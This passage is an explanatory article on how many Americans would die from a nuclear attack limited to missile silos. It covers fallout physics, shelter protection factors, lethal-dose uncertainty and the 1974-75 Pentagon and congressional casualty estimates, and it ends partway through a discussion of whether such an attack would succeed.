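# Deaths from a nuclear attack on missile silos alone: the estimates, fallout and the risk of famine

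## What is a silo-only nuclear attack?

A silo-only nuclear attack targets the underground silos that hold a country's land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and the buried launch centres from which crews would fire them. It does not target cities, factories, airfields or ports. US government analysts, who often used the term "countersilo", studied such attacks at length in the 1970s, when some strategists feared that the Soviet Union might try one. American silos are in thinly populated farm and ranch country, so the blasts would reach relatively few people. But the wind would carry radioactive dust over towns and fields hundreds of miles away, and most of the disagreement about how many people would die is about that dust.

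Strategists use the wider term "counterforce" for any attack on an enemy's nuclear forces. A full counterforce attack on the United States would also strike the bases that hold bombers and missile submarines. In an all-out war, the attacker targets cities and industry as well.

A silo-only attack has almost the same target list as a full counterforce attack. In *The Case for the US ICBM Force*, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2018) counted at least 455 sites that an enemy would have to hit to disarm the United States: 450 silos, three bomber bases (in Louisiana, Missouri and North Dakota) and two submarine bases (in Georgia and Washington state). The five bases matter disproportionately because bomber bases tend to be closer to large populations than silos are.

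In *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions, compared an attack on silos alone with one that also hit the bases. It found that adding the bases raises the civilian toll if everything else stays the same, but that the increase is no greater than the difference made by the size of the weapons, the share of them that burst at the surface, or the weather. An estimate for silos alone can therefore be higher than an estimate for all nuclear forces if it assumes larger weapons or less favorable winds.

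### The American missile fields

A Minuteman silo is a vertical launch tube roughly 80 feet deep under a heavy concrete door, with an equipment room around the top. A passing driver would notice little more than antennas and a security fence, according to the National Park Service's *History of Minuteman Missile Sites*. The Air Force began building 1,000 of these sites in 1961. Another 54 silos held the larger Titan II missile, for a total of 1,054 ICBM silos in the United States in the 1970s.

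It has since closed more than half of them. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, count 400 Minuteman III missiles and 450 silos, in three fields of 150:

- Malmstrom Air Force Base, in Montana
- Minot Air Force Base, in North Dakota
- F.E. Warren Air Force Base, in Wyoming, with silos in Colorado and Nebraska too

There are 45 launch centres, about one for every ten silos. Fifty of the silos are empty because of New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons. To comply, the United States cut its deployed missiles from 450 to 400 but kept every silo, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Air Force keeps the empty silos "warm", ready to take a stored missile, so an attacker would probably hit them too. New START expired in February 2026 and no treaty has replaced it.

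The Air Force plans to replace the Minuteman III, in service since 1970, with a new missile, Sentinel. It first meant to refurbish the old silos but found them too worn, and in spring 2025 it decided to dig 450 new ones. Hadley (2026), in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*, reported in October that just over a quarter of these could go on land the Air Force does not yet own. Most of the rest would be built on the same sites as the silos they replace.

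The Sentinel programme is late and expensive. A Pentagon review in 2024 put its cost at $141 billion, and newer figures were still not ready in September 2026, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*. Stassis (2026) reported in *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* that the first flight test is due in 2027. The Air Force expects to start fielding the missile in the early 2030s, according to Losey (2026) in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook, expect some of the older Minuteman missiles to remain in service until at least 2050.

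The change makes little difference to fallout estimates, because the number of silos stays at 450, in the same five states. The plan the Air Force published in 2023 would reduce only the number of launch centres, from 45 to 24.

### Why silos come first, and what it takes to destroy one

An attacker starting a nuclear war has a strong reason to strike silos first. Their missiles can launch within minutes of a president's order and reach any target in about half an hour. Submarines on patrol are hard to find and bombers can take off, but silos cannot move and their locations are public. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, classed silos as "time urgent" targets, meaning that their missiles may already have been launched if the attacker does not destroy them at once.

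Multiple warheads add to the temptation to attack silos. Kristensen and Korda point out that one missile carrying several independently targeted warheads can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. If those missiles also carry several warheads each, the attacker destroys far more warheads than it uses. An attack on today's American force would use more warheads than it destroyed, because each Minuteman carries only one. By a common rule of thumb, an attacker assigns two warheads to each silo in case one fails or misses, so attacking all 450 silos would take 900 warheads to destroy 400.

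If the United States loaded more warheads onto each missile, an attacker could destroy more of them for each warhead it used. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 800 warheads available for its ICBM force. The campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico notes in *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026) that the Air Force test-flew a Minuteman with two warheads on 3 March 2026.

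Silos are hard to destroy. Leitenberg gives the example of a missile that could destroy a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch of blast pressure but would probably fail against one built for 2,000. To destroy a hardened silo, the attacker has to detonate a warhead very close to it, on the ground or just above, which is why attacks on silos produce so much fallout.

In a surface burst, the fireball touches the ground and draws up soil, which mixes with the bomb's radioactive debris. An airburst explodes high enough to keep the fireball off the ground, so little of the debris lands nearby. Local fallout is the radioactive material that lands within about a day, up to hundreds of miles downwind. People can shelter from it, and analysts rate a shelter by its protection factor, which is the outdoor dose divided by the dose inside.

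The number of warheads and their yield, or explosive energy, largely determine how much radioactive material an attack sends into the air. Two warheads on each of the 1,054 silos of the 1970s would have meant 2,108 explosions, compared with 900 for today's 450 silos. Yield can matter even more. Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack* (2023), by Sébastien Philippe of Princeton University, describes an attack with one or two warheads of about 100 kilotons per silo (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). The article's simulations, by Philippe and colleagues, instead use one 800-kiloton warhead on each of 450 silos. That adds up to 360 megatons, compared with 90 for two 100-kiloton warheads per silo, and would produce four times the radioactivity if the same share of the energy comes from fission.

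### The sponge

By the 1970s missiles had become accurate enough to threaten silos, while submarines remained well hidden. The Air Force argued that the silos' vulnerability was a reason to keep them. General Lew Allen Jr., then head of the Air Force, gave the argument its name in 1978 when he likened the missile fields to "a great sponge" that would soak up Soviet warheads, as Philippe recounts in Scientific American.

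In Kroenig's modern version of the argument, an enemy would need about 900 warheads to attack the silos alone. In 2018, that was roughly two-thirds of Russia's deployed long-range arsenal and far more than China or North Korea owned. Without the silos, the only targets would be five bases, which ten warheads could cover, so even North Korea could contemplate an attack. China had about 260 warheads when Kroenig wrote. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it now has about 620, still fewer than 900, and keeps most of them in storage.

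Defenders of the silos' role as a "sponge" for enemy warheads also say that it would save lives if deterrence failed, because warheads used on silos could not be used on cities. *Political Objectives, Nuclear Forces, and the Enduring Value* (Dodge, 2025) cites calculations in which a nuclear exchange between Russia and the United States causes 75 million casualties with the ICBMs in place and as many as 125 million without them. These figures are for a much wider war than a silo-only attack. The number of lives saved also depends on what the attacker would do with the extra warheads if there were no silos to target, and it could just as well hold them back.

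The simplest objection to the silos is that they attract the attack they are meant to absorb. The Libertarian Institute's *Welcome to America's 'Nuclear Sponge'* argues that it "never made sense to draw a nuclear attack toward the United States." The people who live around the silos would be harmed first, and Philippe notes that the Air Force's environmental report on Sentinel, which is more than 3,000 pages long, does not discuss what would happen to them in an attack.

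Other critics doubt that the sponge adds much deterrence. Kingston Reif, then of the Arms Control Association, asked in Defense One (2021) why Russia would risk an attack when the United States would still have at least 700 warheads at sea to retaliate with. The journalist Fred Kaplan accepts that silos tie up enemy warheads but thinks a dozen missiles could be enough. Kroenig replies that a large nuclear power could strike so small a force first and still keep many warheads in reserve, and that even a small nuclear power would be able to launch a first strike.

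Reif's point seems the harder one to answer. Kroenig concedes that an attack on every silo and every base would still leave the submarines on patrol. The sponge is then worth having only if it deters an enemy whom hundreds of surviving warheads would not. Kroenig replies that such an enemy might also hunt the submarines and hope to frighten a president out of retaliating. That is possible, but it would be difficult for the attacker.

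### An assumption, not a forecast

Analysts can estimate the deaths from a silo-only attack without believing that one will happen. The Office of Technology Assessment wanted to know what such an attack would do to civilians, so its analysts set aside how many missiles the attack would destroy and how the United States would respond. They wrote that it was "sufficient to assume that such an attack is launched". A real attack could depart from that assumption within half an hour.

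The United States keeps open the option of firing its missiles after sensors detect an incoming attack but before the warheads land. This is launch on warning, which officials also call launch under attack. If a president used the option, up to 400 American warheads would be on their way to the attacker, and the enemy's warheads would hit empty silos. People downwind of the silos would be no safer, because the incoming missiles could not be recalled and their explosions would raise the same dust.

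William Perry, a former secretary of defense, and James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, argue that under launch on warning, a false alarm could lead a president to start a nuclear war by mistake. Dodge answers that no missile can launch without an authenticated, encrypted order from the president, and that the missiles are aimed at open ocean anyway. These safeguards protect well against an accidental or unauthorised launch, but much less against a president giving a genuine order because of a false warning.

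Paul Nitze, a long-serving American defence official, made the best-known case that a nuclear war might stop after an attack on silos. In Leitenberg's account of the argument, the Soviet Union could destroy much of the American ICBM force with a small part of its warheads and still have enough left to destroy American cities. A president who understood this might decide not to retaliate. American planners have also hoped to keep a nuclear war small. Official guidance from 2020, quoted by Kristensen and colleagues, says that the United States would try to end any conflict "at the lowest level of damage possible" and that it keeps limited and graduated options for this purpose.

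Richard Garwin, Bernard Brodie, McGeorge Bundy and others rejected Nitze's reasoning. They doubted that the attack would succeed, given the forces of the time. More importantly, they argued that Soviet leaders could never count on an American president not to retaliate, so attacking would put their own cities at risk.

The size of the attack supports the critics' view. A limited option might involve a handful of weapons, but a strike on every silo would mean hundreds of surface bursts across five states, with fallout drifting over many more. A president would have minutes to judge whether cities would be hit next. Even Kroenig, who wants to keep the silos, writes that "It would be impossible to keep such a strike limited." If he is right, estimates for a silo-only attack leave out the deaths from retaliation and whatever followed it.

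## How does fallout from silos kill, and how are the deaths calculated?

Most deaths from a silo-only attack would come from gamma rays, the penetrating radiation given off by fallout on roofs, streets and fields. The blast, heat and immediate radiation of a one-megaton explosion reach only about ten miles.

*Limited Nuclear War*, a 1976 Scientific American article by the physicists Sidney Drell and Frank von Hippel, explains how analysts estimate fallout deaths. Drell had recently sat on an expert panel that told Congress the Pentagon's casualty estimates were too low, and much of the article is about the assumptions behind those estimates. An analyst has to work out how much radioactivity the explosions produce, where it lands, how quickly it fades, how much radiation shelters block, and what share of people the remaining dose would kill. Nobody can know all of these inputs in advance,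 and some can change the estimated death toll severalfold.

### From the silo to the ground

The fireball of a surface burst melts or vaporizes thousands of tons of soil and rock. As the cloud cools, this material and the remains of the bomb condense into particles, many of them heavy enough to fall within a day.

Nearly all of the radioactivity comes from fission, the splitting of uranium and plutonium atoms. Thermonuclear weapons also get energy from fusion, which adds little to fallout. The Pentagon's analysts assumed that fission supplied half of the energy, as Daugherty, Levi and von Hippel did in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* (1986). Doses are proportional to this fraction, so if it were 75 percent, every dose downwind would be one and a half times as large.

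The height of the burst matters more. According to the Pentagon, a one-megaton warhead that exploded about 1,000 feet up would be roughly as good at destroying a Minuteman silo as one that exploded on the surface, though the attacker would have to place it more precisely. Other things being equal, the surface burst could cause four times as many fallout deaths. The higher burst would still produce some local fallout, because the fireball of a one-megaton weapon grows to about a mile across and would touch the ground. Daugherty and colleagues assumed that a low airburst over a silo makes half as much local fallout as a surface burst.

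More fallout does not always mean proportionally more deaths. An appendix to *The Effects of Nuclear War* summarizes government calculations for two warheads on each silo:

- With 550-kiloton warheads, changing one of the two from an airburst to a surface burst tripled the deaths.
- With three-megaton warheads, changing the remaining airburst to a surface burst as well raised the deaths by only about a quarter.
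- With one airburst and one surface burst in both cases, going from 550 kilotons to three megatons multiplied the explosive power by more than five and the deaths by less than three.

This is probably because the heavier attacks had already killed most of the people in the worst areas, so extra radioactivity added deaths only at the edges of the fallout pattern.

The cloud from a one-megaton burst settles at a height of about eight miles and is then about four miles across. The larger particles fall out of it first. About 60 percent of the radioactivity from a surface burst on land comes down as local fallout, though estimates run from 40 to 70 percent. The rest stays aloft on very fine particles for weeks or even years, and most of it decays before the particles land.

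Drell and von Hippel estimated that local fallout takes about eight hours on average to settle. In a wind of 20 miles per hour, a particle would drift 160 miles in that time. The shortest-lived radioactive atoms decay harmlessly in the air before the fallout lands.

Winds also differ with height, which analysts call wind shear. Particles that start high in the cloud pass through different winds from those that start low, so the deposit widens with distance downwind. With a typical shear of one mile per hour for each mile of height, the pattern would be about 25 miles wide 100 miles downwind. A stronger shear would make it wider and shorter, with lower doses spread over more places.

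Raindrops collect fallout particles and bring them down early, which leaves a patch of intense fallout where it is raining and less elsewhere. The cloud from a megaton weapon rises above most rain clouds, though not above the tallest thunderstorms. A 100-kiloton warhead makes a lower cloud, and ordinary rain could wash out part of it. Hills and buildings also create hot spots.

### How quickly the radiation fades

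Fresh fallout contains hundreds of kinds of radioactive atom, some of which last for seconds and others for decades. Each kind decays at its own rate, but their combined gamma radiation follows a simple approximate rule:

R(t) = R₁ × t^(−1.2)

Here t is the number of hours since the explosion, R(t) is the dose rate at that time and R₁ is the dose rate at one hour. The dose rate falls about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time. *Radiological Dose Assessments* gives the example of a place where the rate is 1,000 rads per hour one hour after the explosion (for gamma rays, a rad is practically the same as a rem). The rate there is 100 rads per hour at seven hours and about one rad per hour after two weeks.

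The rule works fairly well for about six months, after which the radiation fades faster than the rule predicts. It applies only once the fallout has stopped arriving, and a second wave of explosions would make it inaccurate. Measurements after real tests have sometimes fitted an exponent as low as 0.9 or as high as 2.

To find the total dose between two times a and b, one adds up the dose rate over the whole period, which means integrating it:

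D = 5 × R₁ × (a^(−0.2) − b^(−0.2))

The small exponent, 0.2, is bad news for anyone who stays. The dose rate drops steeply, but the total keeps climbing for months.

Drell and von Hippel ask what would happen if the fission products from one megaton of fission lay evenly over 1,000 square miles of perfectly flat ground. Ten hours after the explosion, a typical time for fallout to arrive, the dose rate three feet up would be about 250 rem per hour. Working backward, R₁ is about 3,960 rem per hour. Between ten hours and two weeks (336 hours), a person outdoors would therefore receive

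5 × 3,960 × (10^(−0.2) − 336^(−0.2)) ≈ 6,300 rem.

A shelter divides that dose by its protection factor (PF).

| Where the person stays | PF | Dose by the end of two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | 1 | 6,300 rem |
| Ground floor of a house | 3 | 2,100 rem |
| Poorly shielded basement | 10 | 630 rem |
| Basement fully below ground | 20 | 315 rem |
| Best home basement | 40 | 160 rem |

The Pentagon assumed that a dose of 450 rem kills half of the people who receive it (the LD50). People on the ground floor of a house would get more than four times that dose, and almost all of them would die. In a poorly shielded basement the dose would still exceed 450 rem, so more than half would die. Most people in a basement with a protection factor of 20 would live.

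Real ground is uneven, which shields people from some of the radiation and would lower these figures. Gentle unevenness cuts the dose by about 30 percent, and rough hills cut it by 40 or 50 percent. Later reference values for the dose rate from the same deposit are also lower, at about 180 rem per hour at ten hours. The lower rate and gently uneven ground combined would roughly halve every figure in the table. The dose on the ground floor would still be about 1,100 rem, more than twice the LD50.

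Fallout does not land evenly, either. If half of the 1,000 square miles received one and a half times the average deposit and the other half received half the average, people in a basement with a PF of 20 would get about 470 rem in the first area and about 160 in the second. The average would be the same as before, but many people in the first area would now die.

Real fallout patterns can be much more uneven than that. In 1954 the United States tested a 15-megaton bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and fallout reached Rongelap Atoll, about 100 miles away. The outdoor dose over four days was about 3,300 rads at the northern end of Rongelap and about 220 rads at the inhabited southern end, roughly 25 miles away. Drell and von Hippel note that the islanders suffered severe radiation effects and would almost surely have died if they had lived in the north.

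### Shelter

Two feet of earth or 16 inches of concrete gives the protection factor of 50 to 100 that the US civil defence program required of a public shelter in the 1970s. Ordinary homes give much less protection, and the published figures for basements differ. Drell and von Hippel give 20 to 40 for a basement fully below ground, while Daugherty and colleagues use a typical range of 10 to 20. *The Effects of Nuclear War* gives 20 for a basement only if somebody has piled earth over the windows and against the walls. In the worked example, a person would probably die with a protection factor of 10 but probably survive with a factor of 20.

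The Pentagon's analysts assumed that about 60 percent of Americans would find and reach the best shelter in their area, and the other 40 percent would have the protection of an ordinary house. They also assumed people would stay sheltered for 30 days. When they halved the protection factors, deaths rose by more than half.

People sheltering in a basement for thirty days would need water, food, sanitation and, in a northern winter, heat. Without radiation meters, they could not tell when it was safe to leave. Drell and von Hippel cite an American civil defence guide from 1962, never put into practice, that called for 25 staff for every 100 civilians in a shelter. Fleeing by car would be no better for most people, because they could not know where the fallout would land and might be caught in a traffic jam, where a car stops less than half of the radiation.

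Short trips outside also greatly reduce the protection a shelter gives. Daugherty and colleagues consider a person who spends the first two days behind a perfect shield and then goes out for only two hours a day. The effective protection factor falls from infinity to about 20, so they think it unrealistic to assign whole populations factors above 100, as some advocates of civil defence did. They assign a factor of 3 to half of the population and 10 to the other half.

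The danger would continue after people left their shelters. In the worked example, the outdoor dose rate after two weeks is still almost 4 rem per hour. Someone who moved from the basement to the ground floor of the same house would receive about another 830 rem by the end of six months. The body would have time to repair part of the damage, but many people would fall ill and some would die. Anyone in such a place would have to leave the area and would need to know which way to go.

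### What dose kills

Radiation sickness begins with nausea, vomiting and diarrhea. Two or three weeks later, the victim may start to bleed under the skin and from the mouth and gut, and the hair falls out. White blood cells become scarce, so infections the body would normally control can become fatal.

How large a dose it takes is surprisingly uncertain. For decades, official US estimates used an LD50 of 450 rads for people without intensive medical treatment, a value that Daugherty and colleagues considered near the top of the plausible range. They describe two lower estimates:

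- In 1958, Eugene Cronkite and Victor Bond compared blood changes in the Marshall Islanders who had been under the 1954 fallout with those in laboratory dogs. Their work led to an estimate of 350 rads, with deaths beginning at about 200.
- In 1986, Joseph Rotblat used recalculated doses from Hiroshima and arrived at 220 rads.

Neither the islanders nor the Hiroshima victims closely match the people downwind of a silo field. The islanders received about 175 rads, too little to show what dose kills, so researchers had to extrapolate from dogs. Many of the Hiroshima victims also had burns and other injuries, which probably made the radiation more deadly. But cold, hunger and dirty conditions could also make it more deadly for people downwind of a silo attack, so Daugherty and colleagues ran their calculations with lethal doses of 250, 350 and 450 rads.

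The fallout model, a Pentagon program known as WSEG-10, also allows for healing, because the body can survive a larger dose if it arrives slowly. It treats 90 percent of radiation damage as repairable, with 3.3 percent of the remaining damage repaired each day. Whether a person lives then depends on the peak level of unrepaired damage. In the worked example, this peak comes about ten days after the explosion and is equivalent to roughly 4,700 rem outdoors, compared with the 6,300 rem a person would absorb in two weeks.

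In a basement with a PF of 20, the dose would be about 240 rem. That would kill hardly anyone if the LD50 is 450 rem, but nearly half the people there if it is 250. Analysts who agree on the bombs, wind and shelters can therefore still disagree about how many people in basements would survive.

### From doses to a death toll

To get from individual doses to a national total, an analyst divides the map into squares. For each square, the fallout model gives an outdoor dose and the census gives a population. The analyst divides the dose by each protection factor in turn, looks up the chance of death, and multiplies by the number of people with that much shelter. In symbols,

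deaths = sum of N × s × P(D/PF)

over all squares and all kinds of shelter, where N is the population of the square, s is the share of people in that kind of shelter, D is the outdoor dose and P is the probability of death.

Daugherty and colleagues assume that half of the population has a protection factor (PF) of 3 and the other half has a PF of 10. Suppose the LD50 is 350 rads. Where the outdoor dose is 1,050 rads, people with a PF of 3 receive 350 rads and half of them die, while people with a PF of 10 receive 105 rads and survive. A quarter of the people in the square therefore die. Where the outdoor dose is 3,500 rads, everyone with a PF of 3 dies and so does half of the other group, so three-quarters of the people die.

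The size of the areas a model uses can bias its estimate of deaths. Some models used squares 4,000 yards on a side, and others used averages for whole regions. According to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, calculations that spread the population out tend to give fewer deaths than those that account for towns and cities. It also reports that raising protection factors above 40 makes little difference to the calculated totals, although the extra protection might well save a particular person.

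The wind determines which areas the fallout reaches. Drell and von Hippel illustrate this with Whiteman Air Force Base in central Missouri, which was then one of six Minuteman bases and has since lost its missiles. They assumed two one-megaton surface bursts on each of its 150 silos, with half of the energy from fission. In an average wind of 20 miles per hour, the zone in which fallout would kill people indoors stretched to the Illinois-Indiana border, about 325 miles away. At 60 miles per hour, it reached the Virginia border, more than 500 miles away. Winds that fast are not unusual at the heights where fallout spends most of its descent.

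A faster wind also spreads the fallout more thinly, which after a single explosion could bring the dose at the far end below the lethal level. But the attack on Whiteman would produce so much fallout that spreading it would mainly enlarge the area where people die. Drell and von Hippel put the lethal zone at about 2 percent of the land area of the continental United States, or roughly 60,000 square miles. The 300 bursts would release 150 megatons of fission energy. If 60 percent of the radioactivity landed inside the zone, the average deposit per square mile would be one and a half times that in the worked example, where people on the ground floor of a house received 2,100 rem in two weeks.

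Wind direction can matter more than wind speed because it determines whether the fallout lands on cities or on empty land. In one of the Pentagon's calculations, casualties were three times higher with typical March winds than with typical June winds. These winds were monthly averages, and the winds on any one day could cause more or fewer casualties. *The Effects of Nuclear War* compares predicting fallout to forecasting a snowstorm, which meteorologists of the time could not reliably do a day ahead.

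Forecasts have improved since, but the National Research Council's *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) still found large errors in them. Predictions of wind direction near the ground up to a day ahead were typically off by 30 to 50 degrees. For one rural target, an error of 20 degrees either way could change the number of casualties more than twentyfold. The report estimated that shelter could change casualties by a factor of two to eight, and that estimates of the health effects of a given dose were reliable only to within a factor of two. Altogether, it put the uncertainty in casualty estimates at a factor of 10 to 100.

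That range is probably too wide for a silo-only attack. The committee studied single weapons against buried bunkers, and one narrow plume can easily hit or miss a town. Hundreds of bursts in several missile fields would spread fallout over so much ground that a wind that spared one city might well carry fallout to another. The threefold difference between March and June is a better guide to the effect of the season, though a particular day's weather could have a larger effect. Computer models that use real daily weather can test this, and later studies have used them.

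Agreement between fallout models is only limited evidence that they are accurate. The National Research Council committee compared two fallout programs and found that their casualty figures usually matched to within 10 to 30 percent. But scientists had adjusted both programs to fit the same measurements, mainly from ten aboveground tests in good weather. No country has ever set off hundreds of surface bursts in one area on the same day, as an attack on silos could.

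### What the toll leaves out

The government studies that *The Effects of Nuclear War* drew on counted only people who would die within 30 days of the attack. Radiation sickness can take longer to kill. The LD50 normally refers to deaths within 60 days, and someone who absorbed much of the dose in the third or fourth week could easily die after the cutoff. The studies had little data on injuries but suggested about as many injured survivors as deaths.

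The doses in these calculations come almost entirely from gamma rays emitted outside the body. Most particles of local fallout are too large to reach the lungs, and beta rays, the other main radiation, can burn the skin but do not penetrate far. People who drank contaminated milk or water would also receive a dose from inside the body, for example from radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland.

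The LD50 already accounts for a lack of intensive treatment for radiation sickness, but not for deaths among other people who depend on a hospital or a pharmacy. Drell and von Hippel thought the Pentagon's figures were "almost certainly serious underestimates" because they ignored the disruption of medical care and of food and water supplies. Daugherty and colleagues wrote that exposure, starvation and disease could kill as many people as the direct effects, or more. They did not calculate those deaths, so their warning is much weaker evidence than a calculated estimate would be.

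Late cancers are easier to estimate. *The Effects of Nuclear War* adds up the radiation that survivors would absorb over 40 years and calculates the number of illnesses from the total. Even in an attack that also hit bomber and submarine bases, the strikes on silos would cause most of this harm because they would release most of the radiation.

Daugherty and colleagues used risk figures that the National Academy of Sciences had published in 1980. For illustration, if ten million survivors received an average of 100 rads each, their collective dose would be one billion person-rads. By those figures, it would cause between 170,000 and 500,000 fatal cancers. These deaths would occur over several decades and add to a short-term toll that official studies put in the millions.

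The arithmetic depends on the linear no-threshold model, in which cancer risk is proportional to the dose, however small. Critics think very small doses do no harm, and some think they are good for health. In *The Trump administration's reckless attack on radiation protection will have long-term consequences* (von Hippel, 2026), a physicist who worked on the casualty estimates of the 1970s and 1980s calls the idea of health benefits a fringe theory and argues that the administration's distrust of regulation has given it new visibility.

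The dispute makes little difference for people who receive 100 rads, because the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki show a clear excess of cancer at doses like that. It matters much more for people far downwind. If 100 million people received one rad each, the linear model would predict between 17,000 and 50,000 fatal cancers, but there would be none if one rad is harmless.

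## How many American deaths did US government studies of the 1970s predict?

In September 1974 the Pentagon told the Senate that a Soviet attack on every American missile silo would kill about 800,000 people. Ten months later it gave figures of 5.6 million and 18.3 million for heavier attacks on the same silos. A congressional review in 1979 put the range at 2 million to 20 million. The estimates differed because analysts changed their assumptions about the attack and how much shelter people would have.

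### Schlesinger's case for limited options

American policy in the 1960s emphasized "assured destruction", the threat to destroy the Soviet Union as a society in reply to a nuclear attack. James Schlesinger, who became secretary of defense in 1973, thought this threat was no longer enough. *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2006) summarizes his annual report of 4 March 1974 as arguing that the Soviet missile build-up had undercut the old policy and that the United States needed options "other than suicide or surrender". Without them, a president might not answer a Soviet strike on military targets, for fear of losing American cities in return.

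Schlesinger wanted the president to be able to answer a nuclear attack with a similar one. In an example from Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*, the Soviet Union destroys the submarine base at Groton, Connecticut, and the United States destroys the one at Murmansk in return. By early 1974 President Nixon had already signed an order for a "wide range of limited nuclear employment options", according to the National Security Archive, partly so that the United States could show restraint in a war.

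Schlesinger thought limited strikes were less likely than attacks on cities to escalate into all-out war, and that an enemy would find the threat of a small strike easier to believe. To support the policy, the Pentagon asked for missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos and for a much larger civil defence programme.

The argument depended on a limited attack killing far fewer people than an all-out war. Schlesinger told a Senate subcommittee in March 1974 that a strike on American forces might cause "hundreds of thousands" of civilian casualties, "as opposed to tens and hundreds of millions". According to Drell and von Hippel in Scientific American, several senators doubted the estimate, and Clifford Case of New Jersey asked Schlesinger to explain where it came from.

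### The figure of 800,000

Schlesinger returned on 11 September with computer calculations. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on counterforce attacks* records the session. He described an attack with a single one-megaton warhead against each of the 1,054 silos, exploding in a low airburst. He said it would kill fewer than 800,000 people and injure or sicken another 800,000. Together, that was up to 1.6 million casualties, more than the "hundreds of thousands" he had mentioned in March.

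Drell set out the shelter assumptions in a 1976 debate in the magazine Physics Today. A congressional committee reprinted it in the record of a hearing, the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976). The Pentagon assumed that for 30 days:

- 35 percent of Americans would stay in designated public shelters, with protection factors of 50 to 100
- 20 percent would stay in the basements of their homes
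- 45 percent would have only the protection of an ordinary house, a factor of 3

People in public shelters would be safe almost anywhere. Even at the heavily contaminated location in the earlier example, they would receive only about 60 to 130 rem in two weeks. But the predicted death toll was low mainly because the attack used only low airbursts. Shelters mattered less, since almost half of the population would have nothing better than an ordinary house.

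The calculation also left out radiation after the first 30 days. Drell wrote that this was the last 6 percent of the radiation, but that percentage counts all the radiation given off from the first minutes after the explosion. Most of it comes before the fallout reaches anybody far downwind, so the calculation left out a larger share of the dose there. Drell and von Hippel calculated that in a place where fallout arrives after ten hours, a quarter of the dose would still be to come after 40 days.

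Arthur Broyles and Eugene Wigner, the physicists who argued for civil defence in the same debate, replied that radiation received this slowly does less harm because the body repairs most of the damage. They thought people could leave their shelters for reasonably long periods after two weeks and clean up their surroundings or move somewhere safer. Their point about the death rate is fair, but it assumes that people would have a safer place to go and some means of finding it.

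Schlesinger concluded that nobody could dismiss limited nuclear attacks on the grounds that they would cause "massive civilian fatalities and injuries". The Pentagon's annual report for the 1976 fiscal year claimed that moving people away from key bases and sheltering everyone else could hold fallout deaths from a limited Soviet counterforce attack "well under 1 million", if people in the worst-hit places used the available shelters effectively.

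Some of Schlesinger's critics were on the right. In *schlesingers scenario*, the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly took his testimony as proof of the power of the new Soviet missiles and complained that he had not asked for a larger defence budget.

### The recalculation of 1975

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to check the Pentagon's work. OTA assembled a panel that included Drell and was led by Jerome Wiesner, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The panel reported in February 1975 that the casualty figures were "substantially too low for the attacks in question" because the Pentagon had paid too little attention to intermediate and long-term effects.

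The panel also raised a more serious objection, that the attack Schlesinger had described was "evidently not designed to maximize destruction of U.S. ICBM's". A low death toll does little to support his argument if nobody would have a reason to launch the attack. So the panel asked how the toll would change with weather, shelter and weapons, and how many silos each attack would destroy.

The Pentagon answered on 11 July 1975. The committee published the new calculations that September, in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Analyses of effects of limited nuclear warfare*. The record of the 1976 hearing condenses them into a single page. The two main results for silos alone both assumed two warheads on each silo, one in a low airburst and one at the surface:

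- With 550-kiloton warheads, 5.6 million people would die and the attack would destroy 42 percent of the silos.
- With three-megaton warheads, 18.3 million people would die and the attack would destroy 80 percent of the silos.

In two variants, deaths would be under four million if both 550-kiloton warheads burst in the air, and about 20 million if both three-megaton warheads burst at the surface.

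The Pentagon also estimated that a "comprehensive" counterforce attack on silos, 46 bomber bases and two submarine bases would kill 16.3 million people, assuming two one-megaton surface bursts on each silo. The attack would destroy 57 percent of the ICBMs, nine out of ten missile submarines in port and 60 percent of any bombers that had not taken off. It hit more targets than the heavier silo-only attack but killed fewer people, because it used about 2,100 megatons against the silos, compared with 6,300.

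Burst height accounts for a large part of the rise in the estimate for silos alone. A chart in Drell's article gives 3.0 million deaths for a single one-megaton surface burst per silo, with the same generous shelter as in September 1974. Exploding the same warhead at ground level instead of in the air made the attack nearly four times as deadly.

The Pentagon had also cut its protection factors by a quarter. Drell said this was why the attack with two 550-kiloton warheads, only one of which burst at the surface, killed more people than a one-megaton surface burst (5.6 million against 3.0 million). But the difference looks too large for this cut to explain, because even halving the protection factors in the Pentagon's tests raised deaths by only somewhat more than half. The analysts probably changed something else too, perhaps the winds.

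The new estimates ended any claim that a serious attack on the silos would kill fewer than a million people. William Foster, a former head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), said in a written statement to the 1976 hearing that the Pentagon had "backed away" from its first estimate and now accepted that deaths could reach 10 to 20 million. In a letter reprinted in *The Effects of Nuclear War*, senators on the Foreign Relations Committee later credited the panel with "substantially improved analyses".

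The panel's first complaint was that the September figures were too low because they neglected intermediate and long-term effects. The Pentagon's new figures were higher because they assumed more fallout and less shelter, but they still covered only the immediate effects of the explosions and the radiation from fallout.

### Would such an attack be worth making?

Drell objected mainly that the hypothetical attack of September 1974 would fail. He calculated that it would destroy well under half of the silos even if every Soviet missile worked perfectly, although his chart shows a round 50 percent.

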